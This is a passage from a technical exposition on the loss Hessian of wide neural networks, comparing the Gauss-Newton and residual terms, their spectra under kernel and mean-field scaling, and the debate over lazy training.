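$$\nabla^2\phi(f)=\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+\phi'(f)\,\nabla^2f.$$

The last term shrinks with width as before. The other has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $\phi''(f)\|\nabla f\|^2$, which is of order 1 at every width unless $\phi''(f)$ is zero. Each hidden neuron still influences the output only at order $1/\sqrt n$, but the output now curves in response to the combined effect of all the neurons, which is large for a step along the gradient.

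Such a network can have strong negative curvature however wide it is. Take a sigmoid output with squared error, and suppose that $f=2$ on an example whose target is 0. The prediction is 0.88, so the network is confidently wrong. Here $\phi'=0.105$ and $\phi''=-0.080$. Apart from a part that vanishes with width, the curvature of the loss along the gradient is

$$\big(\phi'^2+r\,\phi''\big)\|\nabla f\|^2=(0.011-0.070)\,\|\nabla f\|^2=-0.059\,\|\nabla f\|^2.$$

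Counting the sigmoid as part of the loss moves the negative term from $S$ to $G$, so $S$ is small again. But the loss is then no longer convex in the output, so $G$ can have negative eigenvalues. With softmax cross-entropy, counting the softmax as part of the loss leaves $G$ with no negative eigenvalues, because this loss is convex in the outputs before the softmax.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect by measuring changes in the tangent kernel during training, which can occur only if the model Hessian is not zero. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 30 to 1,000,000 neurons on 60 artificial data points in three classes. In one comparison, they computed the kernel before and after the softmax using the same network parameters throughout training, so any difference came from the softmax. The kernel before the softmax changed less and less as the width grew, while the kernel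 after it changed substantially at every width. A network with a nonlinear swish function on its output behaved like the one with the softmax.

### A narrow layer

A bottleneck has a similar effect inside the network. Suppose that one hidden layer has a single neuron, with signal $s$, and that all other layers are wide. The earlier layers affect the output only through $s$, so one can write $f=g(s)$, where $g$ stands for all the later layers. Restricted to the weights before the bottleneck, the model Hessian is

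$$g''(s)\,\nabla s\,\nabla s^\top+g'(s)\,\nabla^2s.$$

For the earlier layers, $g$ is a nonlinear output function. It remains nonlinear at any width. With one wide hidden layer after the bottleneck,

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_js),\qquad g''(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j v_j\,w_j^2\,\sigma''(w_js).$$

This is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, divided by $\sqrt n$, so it is typically of order 1. A change in $s$ reaches all $n$ later neurons at full strength. The step need not be divided among them, so the argument that limited the curvature no longer applies.

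Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the operator norm of the model Hessian for a network with a linear bottleneck neuron and the activation $z^2/2$ in the wide layers before and after it. With standard Gaussian weights, $g''(s)$ has mean 0 and variance 3. Some draws of the weights bring it close to zero, so the bound holds only with high probability. For any chosen probability below 1, there is a positive constant that the norm exceeds with that probability, however wide the other layers are.

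A wider bottleneck weakens the effect, consistent with the rule that the smallest width sets the scale. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept two hidden layers at 10,000 neurons and varied the width of the layer between them from 3 to 1,000. The relative change of the kernel during training fell roughly as one over the square root of the bottleneck's width.

A few poorly connected neurons disrupt a network's near-linearity less than a whole narrow layer does. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) calls a neuron with few incoming connections a "bottleneck neuron", and shows that a wide network with a fixed number of them is still nearly linear in its parameters. After a narrow layer, every neuron in the next layer is a bottleneck neuron, and these neurons make up a fixed fraction of the network. Extra trainable connections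 that bypass the narrow layer can restore the small model Hessian if they give almost all of these neurons many inputs.

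## How the two spectra combine

In a wide network, the spectrum of $H$ is close to the union of the spectra of $G$ and $S$, with a few large eigenvalues from $G$ and many small ones from $S$. The eigenvalues of a sum of two matrices usually depend on the angles between their eigenvectors as well as on their separate eigenvalues. For $G$ and $S$, the separate eigenvalues are nearly enough because, as Jacot and colleagues proved in their paper on the Hessian, the Frobenius norm of $GS$ tends to zero as the width grows.

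### What a vanishing product implies

Suppose first that $GS$ is exactly zero. If $Sv=\mu v$ with $\mu\neq0$, then $Gv=GSv/\mu=0$, so $Hv=\mu v$. Because both matrices are symmetric, $SG$ is also zero, so the same argument works with $G$ and $S$ swapped. Every non-zero eigenvalue of either matrix is therefore an eigenvalue of $H$, and $H$ has no other non-zero eigenvalues.

In a real network the product is small instead of zero. A general inequality gives its size:

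$$\|GS\|_F\le\|G\|_F\,\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}.$$

With the data fixed, the first factor on the right has a finite limit, and the theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that the second is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. In the two-layer linear network with $x=1$, $y=1$ and $f=0$, the norm of the product is exactly $2/\sqrt n$. At $n=10{,}000$ this is 0.02, while the Frobenius norms of $G$ and $S$ are 2 and 1.41.

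Jacot and colleagues took a more direct route. For squared error and one output, writing out the product gives

$$\|GS\|_F^2=\frac{1}{M^4}\sum_{i,j,k,l}r_k\,r_l\,\Theta(x_i,x_j)\;\nabla f(x_i)^\top\nabla^2f(x_k)\,\nabla^2f(x_l)\,\nabla f(x_j).$$

The sum has a fixed number of terms and the kernel has a finite limit, so it is enough to show that the last factor, a gradient times two model Hessians times a gradient, tends to zero. Their proof adds one layer at a time. Once the earlier layers are infinitely wide, each new layer contributes sums over its $n$ neurons with a factor $1/n^2$ in front, so the total is of order $1/n$. (They justify this step by saying that all the summands have mean zero. Some do not, but the factor $1/n^2$ is sufficient without it.)

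Jacot and colleagues use the word "orthogonal" for this result, but the theorem does not imply that $S$ is weaker along the output's gradient than in other directions. In the linear network, $S$ changes the length of every vector, including the gradient, by the same factor $|a|=|rx|/\sqrt n$, and the product vanishes because $S$ is weak in every direction.

### The moments add up

Expanding the third moment of $H$, for example, gives

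$$\mathrm{Tr}(H^3)=\mathrm{Tr}(G^3)+3\,\mathrm{Tr}(G^2S)+3\,\mathrm{Tr}(GS^2)+\mathrm{Tr}(S^3).$$

In every mixed term a $G$ stands next to an $S$. For $k\ge3$, the trace of such a term is at most $\|GS\|_F$ times the Frobenius norms of the other $k-2$ factors. These norms stay bounded, so the mixed terms vanish. For $k=2$ there are no other factors, but the rank of $G$ supplies the bound $|\mathrm{Tr}(GS)|\le\sqrt{MK}\,\|GS\|_F$. Hence, for every $k$,

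$$\mathrm{Tr}(H^k)-\mathrm{Tr}(G^k)-\mathrm{Tr}(S^k)\to0.$$

For $k \ge 3$, $\mathrm{Tr}(S^k)$ also vanishes, and the moments of $H$ approach those of $G$ alone. In the linear network, the fourth moment of $H$ is about 16. It exceeds the sum of the fourth moments of $G$ and $S$ by 0.16 at $n=100$ and by 0.0016 at $n=10{,}000$.

Dyer and Gur-Ari have a counting rule that predicts this rate for mixed terms. It applies to averages, over random weights, of products of $m$ factors. Each factor is the output or one of its derivatives, and the parameter indices are summed in pairs. Put factors that share an index into the same group, and let $n_e$ and $n_o$ be the numbers of groups with an even and an odd number of factors. The average is then at most of order

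$$n^{\,n_e+n_o/2-m/2}.$$

In the average of $\mathrm{Tr}(GS)$, two gradients and a model Hessian form a group of three, and the output $f$ from the residual forms a group of one. With $n_e=0$, $n_o=2$ and $m=4$, the exponent is $-1$. The part with the target in place of $f$ averages to zero because it contains an odd number of output weights. Dyer and Gur-Ari measured the average of $\mathrm{Tr}(GS)$ in the same experiments as the average kernel, and the fitted exponents were $-0.98$ for linear networks, $-1.03$ for ReLU and $-1.01$ for $\tanh$.

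The general rule is a conjecture, though Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for linear networks, for smooth networks with one hidden layer, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. The rule bounds the power of $n$ but does not give the coefficient. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, developed diagrams for calculating the finite-width corrections to the kernel's statistics.

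### From moments to individual eigenvalues

High moments are almost blind to the small eigenvalues. Two standard inequalities for symmetric matrices fill this gap. Sort the eigenvalues of each matrix from largest to smallest. Adding $S$ to $G$ then moves no eigenvalue by more than the operator norm of $S$:

$$|\lambda_j(H)-\lambda_j(G)|\le\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}.$$

This locates the outliers. For the bulk, start from $S$ and add $G$, which has rank at most $MK$ and, for a convex loss, no negative eigenvalues:

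$$\lambda_j(S)\le\lambda_j(H)\le\lambda_{j-MK}(S).$$

In any interval, the numbers of eigenvalues of $H$ and $S$ therefore differ by at most $MK$. In particular, adding $G$ removes at most $MK$ of the negative eigenvalues of $S$. When the data are fixed, $MK$ stays constant while the number of eigenvalues in the bulk grows with the width, so nearly all of the bulk, including its negative part, remains in $H$.

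The small non-zero eigenvalues of $G$ are harder to find in the spectrum of $H$. Suppose that $G$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue $\lambda$ with eigenvector $u$, and that $S$ has curvature $a$ and $-a$ along two perpendicular directions with $u$ midway between them. In that plane the eigenvalues of $H$ are

$$\frac\lambda2\pm\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2}{4}+a^2}.$$

In the linear network, where $\lambda=2$ and $a=0.01$, the eigenvalue of $G$ is easy to recognise in the Hessian's spectrum. For the ReLU network with 1,000 perpendicular inputs, $G$ has 999 eigenvalues of only 0.00084. With $\lambda=0.00084$ and the same $a$, the formula gives 0.0104 and $-0.0096$, neither of which is close to $\lambda$. If the operator norm of $S$ were $1/\sqrt n$, the width would have to exceed 1.4 million for the norm to fall below 0.00084. Residuals of opposite sign can partly cancel in $S$, which lowers the required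 width. Still, the union of the spectra is a reliable guide only to eigenvalues of $G$ well above the norm of $S$.

### Conditions of the proof

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues has the same conditions as their limit for the moments of $G$: a fixed number of examples, a smooth activation function and layer widths that go to infinity one after another. Because of this sequential limit, the theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not strictly apply to a network whose layers all have the same width, although they expect the proof could be extended. At initialisation, the inequality for $\|GS\|_F$ above does not need a sequential limit, because Liu and colleagues' bound on $S$ depends only on the smallest width.

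The loss must also have a bounded gradient wherever the loss is bounded, as squared error and cross-entropy do. The result covers training by continuous-time gradient descent, but only up to a fixed time $T$. It does not give the network width needed for longer training.

Fixing the number of examples matters most for the spectrum. $\|GS\|_F$ can remain small even as $M$ grows, because $\|G\|_F$ stays bounded. But the smaller eigenvalues of $G$ tend to shrink into the bulk of $S$ as $M$ grows. The bound of $MK$ on the number of displaced eigenvalues also becomes uninformative once $MK$ is comparable with the number of eigenvalues in the bulk.

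### Tests on moments and eigenvectors

Jacot and colleagues' comparison on 250 random networks of width 5,000 also tests additivity, because they predicted the moments of $H$ by adding the separate limits for $G$ and $S$. The first four moments matched the predictions at initialisation and during training, both for a smooth ReLU and for a version shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The two hidden layers had equal widths, so the agreement also supports the result outside the sequential limit. However, only the first two moments are evidence about $S$, because $S$ hardly affects the third and fourth.

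In another experiment, they computed $v^\top Gv$ and $v^\top Sv$ for the 20 leading eigenvectors $v$ of each matrix. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and used the rescaled ReLU, and the data were 256 images of the same kind. Directions with large curvature in one matrix had small curvature in the other. $Sv$ can still be large when $v^\top Sv$ is small, because positive and negative curvature can cancel along $v$, as they do along the output's gradient in the linear network.

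Dyer and Gur-Ari extended the evidence to ReLU networks with two hidden layers, using 100 images from each of two MNIST classes. They estimated the moments of $H$ from its products with 1,000 random vectors. At initialisation, the first, third and fourth moments of $H$ were close to those of the tangent kernel, while the second differed by an amount comparable to its own size. This is expected because $S$ has zero trace in a ReLU network and contributes only to the second moment. After training had removed the residuals, all four moments were close to those of the tangent kernel.

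### Why the outliers move by only 1/n

The operator norm of $S$ limits the shift in the outliers to order $1/\sqrt n$, but Dyer and Gur-Ari measured a shift that fell as $1/n$ in networks with two hidden layers. They used ten images from each of two MNIST classes and averaged over 100 random draws at each width. They suggested that perturbation theory could explain the same rate in networks with one hidden layer, but did not work out the explanation.

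The calculation is short. Let $v$ be a unit eigenvector of $G$ whose eigenvalue $\lambda$ is well separated from the others, and let $w_j$ and $\lambda_j$ be the remaining eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $G$. To second order in $S$, the corresponding eigenvalue of $H$ is

$$\lambda+v^\top Sv+\sum_j\frac{(w_j^\top Sv)^2}{\lambda-\lambda_j}.$$

If $\lambda$ is much larger than every $\lambda_j$, the sum is at most about $\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2/\lambda$, which is of order $1/n$. When $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue, the sum is never negative, so it can only raise the outlier.

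The size of $S$ alone would allow the first-order term to be as large as $1/\sqrt n$, but random signs make it smaller. With one training example, $v$ is the normalised gradient of the output, and

$$v^\top Sv=\frac{r}{\lambda}\,\nabla f^\top\,\nabla^2f\,\nabla f.$$

In a network with one hidden layer, each of the three derivatives has a factor of $1/\sqrt n$. Each neuron contributes terms with one or three factors of its output weight, so its contribution has a random sign. The $n$ contributions therefore add up to about $\sqrt n$ times a typical one, and the product is of order $\sqrt n\times n^{-3/2}=1/n$. With several examples, $v$ is a combination of output gradients, and the same estimate applies to each combination of examples.

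For the linear network, the first-order term is $rf/n$ and the second-order term is $r^2/(2n)$. Their sum, $r(r+2f)/(2n)$, is the shift found from the exact eigenvalues.

### The random-matrix model of Pennington and Bahri

Two years before these results, Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, combined the two spectra in a different way. They studied critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and replaced $G$ and $S$ with random matrices that have well-known spectra. Lecture slides by Tanner, in *Random DNN training landscape*, set out the model for a network with $n$ inputs, $n$ hidden neurons and $n$ outputs, trained with squared error. Such a network has $2n^2$ weights and must fit $nM$ numbers. The ratio of the two is

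$$\varphi=\frac{2n}{M}.$$

In the model, the residuals are independent Gaussians with variance $2\varepsilon$, where the energy $\varepsilon$ is the loss per output. $G$ is modelled as a Wishart matrix, the product of a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with its transpose. Its non-zero eigenvalues lie between $(1-\sqrt\varphi)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt\varphi)^2$. $S$ is modelled as a Wigner matrix, a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries. Its eigenvalues have a semicircular distribution between $-2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ and $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

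The model also assumes that $G$ and $S$ are freely independent. Roughly speaking, their eigenvectors are in general position, as if one matrix had been rotated at random relative to the other. The spectrum of the sum then follows from the separate spectra. Let $s(\lambda)$ be the average of $1/(\lambda-t)$ over all eigenvalues $t$ of $H$. It satisfies

$$\lambda=\frac1s+\frac{1}{1-\varphi s}+2\varepsilon s,$$

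where the second term on the right comes from $G$ and the third from $S$. This is a cubic equation in $s$. Where it has complex solutions, the density of eigenvalues at $\lambda$ is the size of the imaginary part of $s$ divided by $\pi$.

For $\varphi<1$ the model has no negative eigenvalues until the energy exceeds a critical value,

$$\varepsilon_c=\frac{1}{16}\Big(1-20\varphi-8\varphi^2+(1+8\varphi)^{3/2}\Big).$$

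This is 0.125 when $\varphi$ is close to zero, 0.044 at $\varphi=1/4$, 0.011 at $\varphi=1/2$ and zero at $\varphi=1$. Just above $\varepsilon_c$, the fraction of negative eigenvalues is approximately

$$\alpha\approx\alpha_0(\varphi)\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c}{\varepsilon_c}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The exponent comes from the shape of the spectrum at its lower edge, where the density rises as the square root of the distance from the edge. As the energy increases, the edge moves below zero in proportion to $\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c$, so the area under the density below zero grows as $(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c)^{3/2}$. A refined version for ReLU networks has a different spectrum for $S$ and a different $\varepsilon_c$, but the same exponent. Pennington and Bahri report that simulations support it.

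The model describes networks whose width and number of examples grow together, so that $\varphi$ stays fixed. If the width grows while the data stay fixed, $\varphi$ grows without limit and free independence no longer describes how $G$ and $S$ combine. For freely independent matrices,

$$\|GS\|_F^2=\frac{\|G\|_F^2\,\|S\|_F^2}{P}.$$

In the model, both squared norms on the right grow in proportion to $P$, so the product grows too. In a wide network with fixed data, both norms stay finite and the product vanishes. The formula holds exactly for the linear network with one hidden layer, where both sides are $4/n$ in the numerical case above, but it can give the wrong rate for deeper networks. With two hidden layers, $P$ is about $n^2$, so the right side is of order $1/n^2$, but the left side is of order $1/n$. This happens because the gradient of a deeper network lies disproportionately in the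 directions where $S$ acts, so the two matrices are less orthogonal than a random rotation would make them.

The Wishart assumption also fails. With fixed data, the tangent kernel determines the eigenvalues of $G$, and one of them is usually far larger than the rest.

*Tensor Programs III* (2020) later proved free independence in random networks in the limit of large width, but for other matrices, namely the weight matrices and the diagonal matrices formed from the signals that enter the neurons. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) compared $H$, $G$ and $S$ in trained networks with the Wigner and Wishart matrices used in the model. It reports a more promising resemblance to sparse random graphs and products of random matrices.

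### Where G dominates and where it does not

$G$ dominates the Hessian of a wide network in operator norm, but not in several other measures. The table shows how these measures grow with width at initialisation, under kernel scaling with fixed data.

| Measure | $G$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Operator norm | constant | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Frobenius norm | constant | constant |
| Number of non-zero eigenvalues | at most $MK$ | at least about $n$ |
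| Curvature along a random direction | $1/P$ | $1/P$ |
| Curvature in the null space of $G$ | 0 | up to $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Curvature along the loss gradient | constant | $1/n$ |

The null space of $G$ is almost the whole parameter space, and all the curvature there comes from $S$. Increasing the width weakens this curvature but does not make it positive.

A random direction lies almost entirely in the null space of $G$. In the linear network with $x=1$, $y=1$ and $f=0$, the average of $v^\top Gv$ over random unit vectors $v$ is $2/P$, and the standard deviation of $v^\top Sv$ is also $2/P$. The loss curves downwards along roughly 28% of random directions, and this share does not fall as the width grows. Counting negative eigenvalues or sampling random directions can therefore make the loss look far from convex, even when all the negative curvature is small compared with the outlier eigenvalues.

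### Curvature along the gradient

Gradient descent does not move in random directions. For squared error the gradient of the loss is $J^\top r/M$, a combination of the output gradients, so it has no component in the null space of $G$. Along the unit vector in this direction, $G$ has curvature

$$\frac{r^\top\Theta^2r}{M\,r^\top\Theta r}.$$

The contribution of $G$ to the curvature along the gradient is an average of the eigenvalues of $G$ that gives extra weight to the large ones. In the ReLU network with 1,000 perpendicular inputs, if the residuals are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, about a thousandth of their squared length lies in the direction associated with the dominant eigenvalue, 0.160. But the curvature along the gradient is typically about 0.026, some 30 times the other eigenvalues. The contribution of $S$ is of order $1/n$ and involves the same product of two gradients and a model Hessian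 as the first-order shift of the outliers.

Littwin and Wolf (2020), in *On the Convex Behavior of Deep Neural Networks*, studied this curvature in linear networks with random weights and in trained nonlinear ones. For a linear network with a single training input of length 1, they proved that $\nabla f^\top\nabla^2f\,\nabla f$ has mean zero and a typical size of

$$\frac{n_1+n_2+\dots}{n_0^{3/2}},$$

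where $n_0$ is the number of inputs and the numerator adds up the widths of the later layers. They used the usual parameterisation, in which the squared length of $\nabla f$ is about $(n_1+n_2+\dots)/n_0$. Dividing by this length leaves a contribution from $S$ of order $1/\sqrt{n_0}$ along the unit gradient.

The result surprised Littwin and Wolf because it means that the number of inputs matters as well as the width. If the number of inputs grows with the width $n$, the contribution of $S$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ while that of $G$ stays constant. If the number of inputs is fixed, the contribution of $S$ stays constant while that of $G$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the ratio of $S$ to $G$ falls as $1/n$, as it does under kernel scaling.

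They then measured separately how much $G$ and $S$ contributed to the curvature along the gradient in eight-layer fully connected networks of width 50, 200 and 400. The networks learned random binary labels for 1,000 random inputs of unit length. Throughout training, the total curvature stayed close to the part from $G$, and the part from $S$ started nearer to zero in the wider networks. The input dimension equalled the width in each case, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of width from that of input dimension.

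For larger networks, they inferred the curvature from the change in the loss after each step. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using one to five times a base number of channels. The curvature was positive for most of training, and typically larger in wider networks. Their formula omits the factor of one half in the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion, so the values are half what they should be, but the signs are unaffected. The increase with width need not mean that $S$ matters less, because they did not divide by the squared length of the gradient and because $G$ grows with width under the usual parameterisation.

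The curvature was largest at the start and end of training and close to zero in between. Littwin and Wolf note that $G$ can contribute little even when the gradient is long if the gradients of different examples are perpendicular. With $M$ perpendicular output gradients of equal length, the curvature of $G$ along any combination of them is $1/M$ of its value for a single example. A much smaller contribution from $S$ is then enough to make the curvature along the gradient negative.

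## How the scaling of the output decides which term dominates

The negative curvature of a wide network is weak partly because of the factor $1/\sqrt n$ in front of its output. A smaller factor shrinks both terms of the Hessian, but it shrinks $G$ faster than $S$. At a factor of $1/n$, the two are comparable in strength at every width.

### The ratio for a general output exponent

Take a network with one hidden layer and a scalar input, and leave the power of $n$ open:

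$$f(x)=n^{-b}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\sigma(w_ix).$$

The output exponent $b$ is $1/2$ for kernel scaling, which all the earlier results assume, and $1$ for mean-field scaling. Each first derivative of $f$ is $n^{-b}$ times a number that does not depend on the width. There are $2n$ of them, so the squared length of the gradient is of order $n\times n^{-2b}=n^{1-2b}$, and so is the largest eigenvalue of $G$.

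The model Hessian still has one block per neuron, now with $n^{-b}$ in front, so its operator norm is of order $n^{-b}$ and that of $S$ is of order $|r|\,n^{-b}$. Dividing gives

$$\frac{\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\|G\|_{\mathrm{op}}}\sim\frac{|r|\,n^{-b}}{n^{1-2b}}=|r|\,n^{b-1}.$$

This is $1/\sqrt n$ at kernel scaling and constant at mean-field scaling. Riedl and colleagues study exponents strictly between the two, and the same power of $n$ appears in their condition on damping.

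In the Frobenius norm the ratio is larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$, because $S$ has about $n$ eigenvalues of similar size and $G$ has only a few. The ratio is then $|r|\,n^{b-1/2}$, which grows with width when $b > 1/2$.

### The linear network at three exponents

For the two-layer linear network with $n=10{,}000$, $x=1$, $y=1$ and $f=0$, the eigenvalue of $G$ is $2n^{1-2b}$ and the eigenvalues of $S$ are $\pm n^{-b}$.

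| Output exponent $b$ | Eigenvalue of $G$ | Operator norm of $S$ | Ratio $S/G$, operator norm | Ratio $S/G$, Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.71 |
| 3/4 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 71 |

The change of variables that gave the exact spectrum at kernel scaling works for any $b$. At $b=1$, $nH$ has $n-1$ eigenvalues at $1$, $n-1$ at $-1$, and two at $1\pm\sqrt2$, or $2.41$ and $-0.41$. The most negative eigenvalue, $-1$, is therefore 41% of the largest in magnitude, compared with 0.5% at kernel scaling and this width. Making the network wider does not reduce this ratio, because none of these values depends on the width.

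$S$ also raises the largest eigenvalue from 2 to 2.41, so it is no longer close to that of $G$. The spectrum of $H$ was nearly the union of the spectra of $G$ and $S$ only because the product $GS$ vanished. Here the product of $nG$ and $nS$ has Frobenius norm 2 at every width.

### Mean-field scaling as a larger target

At $b=1$ a gradient step with a fixed learning rate changes the output by only about $1/n$, so one multiplies the learning rate by $n$ to compensate. This has the same effect as multiplying the loss, and therefore the Hessian, by $n$. If $f$ is the output at kernel scaling, the mean-field output is $f/\sqrt n$, and for squared error

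$$n\cdot\tfrac12\Big(\frac{f}{\sqrt n}-y\Big)^2=\tfrac12\big(f-\sqrt n\,y\big)^2.$$

Mean-field training is therefore kernel-scaled training with a target $\sqrt n$ times as large. $G$ does not involve the target, so it stays the same. $S$ is proportional to the residual, so it grows by a factor of $\sqrt n$. At $n=10{,}000$, a network whose initial output is typically about 1 has to reach 100.

Jacot and colleagues derive the same result for deep networks and other losses. Dividing the output by $\sqrt n$ turns the Hessian into $G/n+S/\sqrt n$, and multiplying the learning rate by $n$ rescales this to $G+\sqrt n\,S$. The $k$-th moment of the $S$ term is therefore multiplied by $n^{k/2}$. These scalings are exact when the derivatives of the loss are evaluated at the rescaled output.

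Their statements about the limit are more tentative. The theorem on the moments of $H$ sends the layer widths to infinity one after another, whereas dividing by $\sqrt n$ assumes that all layers have the same width. They therefore conjecture that the theorem also holds when the layers grow together. If it does, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\sqrt n$ tends to a Gaussian with mean zero and $\mathrm{Tr}(H^2)/n$ tends to a constant. For squared error, both limits depend on the targets but not on the initial outputs, which vanish. They also write, without a proof, that the higher moments and the operator norm of the enlarged $S$ "should not vanish". At kernel scaling these quantities tend to zero, but the theorem doesn't give the rate, so it doesn't determine whether they still vanish when $S$ is multiplied by the growing factor.

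For the operator norm, results from the earlier sections nearly close this gap. The bound of Liu and colleagues on the model Hessian keeps $\sqrt n\,\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ bounded, up to logarithms. In the other direction, $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)$ is at most the rank of $S$ times $\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2$, and with $h$ hidden layers the rank is at most $2hnMK$, so

$$\sqrt n\,\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}\ge\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)}{2hMK}}.$$

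If the second moment keeps its positive limit when all layers grow together, the enlarged $S$ cannot vanish. A network with one hidden layer has only one width, so no conjecture is needed.

Jacot and colleagues also suggest that $\|S\|_F\gg\|G\|_F$ may characterise the regime in which the tangent kernel changes during training. The case $b=3/4$ is evidence against this, because $\|S\|_F/\|G\|_F$ grows as $n^{1/4}$ and yet the kernel becomes constant during training as the width grows. The corresponding ratio of operator norms shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$.

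### Why feature learning needs the model Hessian

Feature learning means that the hidden activations adapt to the data during training. If the tangent kernel stays fixed, the network trains like a linear model whose features the random initial weights have already determined. The gradient of the kernel with respect to the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta\Theta(x,x')=\nabla^2f(x)\,\nabla f(x')+\nabla^2f(x')\,\nabla f(x),$$

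so the kernel can change only if the model Hessian is not zero. Liu and colleagues show that if the operator norm of the model Hessian stays below $\epsilon$ within a distance $R$ of the initial weights, the kernel changes by at most order $\epsilon R$ there, given a bounded gradient.

How much it changes depends on how far the weights must move, which is about $|r|/\|\nabla f\|$ for a residual $r$. A step of this length changes the gradient by at most $\|\nabla^2f\|$ times its length, which relative to the gradient is

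$$\frac{|r|\,\|\nabla^2f\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\sim|r|\,n^{b-1}.$$

This is the ratio of $S$ to $G$ again.

For the linear network the change can be found exactly. In the coordinates $p$ and $q$, gradient descent with very small steps stretches $p$ and shrinks $q$ by the same factor, so the product $|p||q|$ stays at $n$. Reaching the target requires $|p|^2-|q|^2=2n^b$, and the kernel is $n^{-2b}(|p|^2+|q|^2)$. By the end of training it has therefore grown by the factor

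$$\sqrt{1+n^{2b-2}}.$$

At $n=10{,}000$ this growth is 0.005% for $b=1/2$, 0.5% for $b=3/4$ and 41% for $b=1$. The first two figures are well below $n^{b-1}$ because the first-order change cancels when the output starts at zero. Each coordinate of $p$ grows by 0.5% at kernel scaling and by 55% at mean-field scaling.

Negative curvature can itself lead a network to learn new features. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied a mean-field network with one hidden layer and trained only the hidden weights. They proved that, for a convex loss, the smallest eigenvalue of $nH$ exceeds that of $nS$ by at most a constant times $1/n$. Along a step that changes the weights of a single neuron, $S$ contributes curvature of order $1/n$ and $G$ only of order $1/n^2$, so $G$ cannot cancel the strongest negative curvature of $S$.

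Montanari and Wang study a setting where the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension and the labels depend on a few unknown directions in input space. Some of these directions are "hard" because early gradients carry no information about them. For example, if the label is the square of the input's component along a direction, opposite inputs have the same label. They proved that, after a fixed number of steps, the Hessian has a negative outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector is correlated with the hard directions if there are enough examples per input dimension, but no such eigenvector exists if there are too few. They hypothesise that gradient descent then escapes along this eigenvector, and their simulations support this.

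### The lazy-training criterion and the dispute over it

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a model behaves throughout like its first-order expansion around the initial parameters. Their criterion comes from a single gradient step with a small learning rate $\eta$. The step changes the loss by the relative amount $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2/L$, and it changes the model's first derivative by a relative amount of at most $\eta\|\nabla L\|\,\|\nabla^2f\|/\|\nabla f\|$. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the derivative has changed much. For squared error, up to constant factors, this becomes

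$$\kappa=\|r\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\ll1.$$

With one training example and one output, $\kappa$ equals the ratio of the operator norms of $S$ and $G$. With more examples, and norms taken over the whole training set, $\kappa$ is an upper bound on that ratio.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. In a more careful version of the argument, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between the trained model and its linear expansion, relative to the initial residual, by about $K^2\kappa$ after $K$ steps. For one hidden layer they prove that the average $\kappa$ is at most of order

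$$n^{-1/2}+n^{b-1}.$$

The $n^{-1/2}$ term comes from the random initial output and the $n^{b-1}$ term from the target. Wide networks therefore train lazily for every $b<1$, and mean-field scaling ($b=1$) is the critical case. Lowering $b$ below $1/2$ does not improve the bound, because the initial output then grows with the width and keeps the residual large.

The same criterion applies to models that are not wide. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ gives

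$$\kappa_\alpha=\frac{\|\alpha f-y\|}{\alpha}\,\frac{\|\nabla^2f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

which falls as $1/\alpha$ if the initial output is zero. Chizat and colleagues conclude that laziness is not specific to neural networks and results from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, more than from the number of parameters.

Liu and colleagues argue that rescaling does not explain why wide networks have a constant kernel. A large $\alpha$ has the same effect as dividing the target by $\alpha$, which nobody does in practice, and the argument requires an initial output of zero, whereas kernel-scaled networks start with outputs of order 1. They write $\kappa$ as the product of the residual and $\|\nabla^2f\|/\|\nabla f\|^2$. In their account, rescaling makes the residual small, while increasing the width makes the second factor small and does not change the residual. They acknowledge that Chizat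 and colleagues' analysis of two-layer networks does not rely on rescaling.

Which factor shrinks is partly a matter of units. One can equally leave the residual of the rescaled model at $\|y\|$ and assign the $1/\alpha$ to its derivatives. A split that avoids the ambiguity measures the target against the typical initial output, which is of order $n^{1/2-b}$:

$$n^{b-1}=n^{-1/2}\times n^{b-1/2}.$$

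The factor $n^{-1/2}$ comes from the width and is the same for every $b$, while $n^{b-1/2}$ is the size of the target relative to the initial output. At kernel scaling this relative size is 1 and the width alone makes $\kappa$ small, so Liu and colleagues are right about these networks. At mean-field scaling the relative size is $\sqrt n$, which cancels the effect of the width, so Chizat and colleagues are right that having many parameters does not guarantee laziness.

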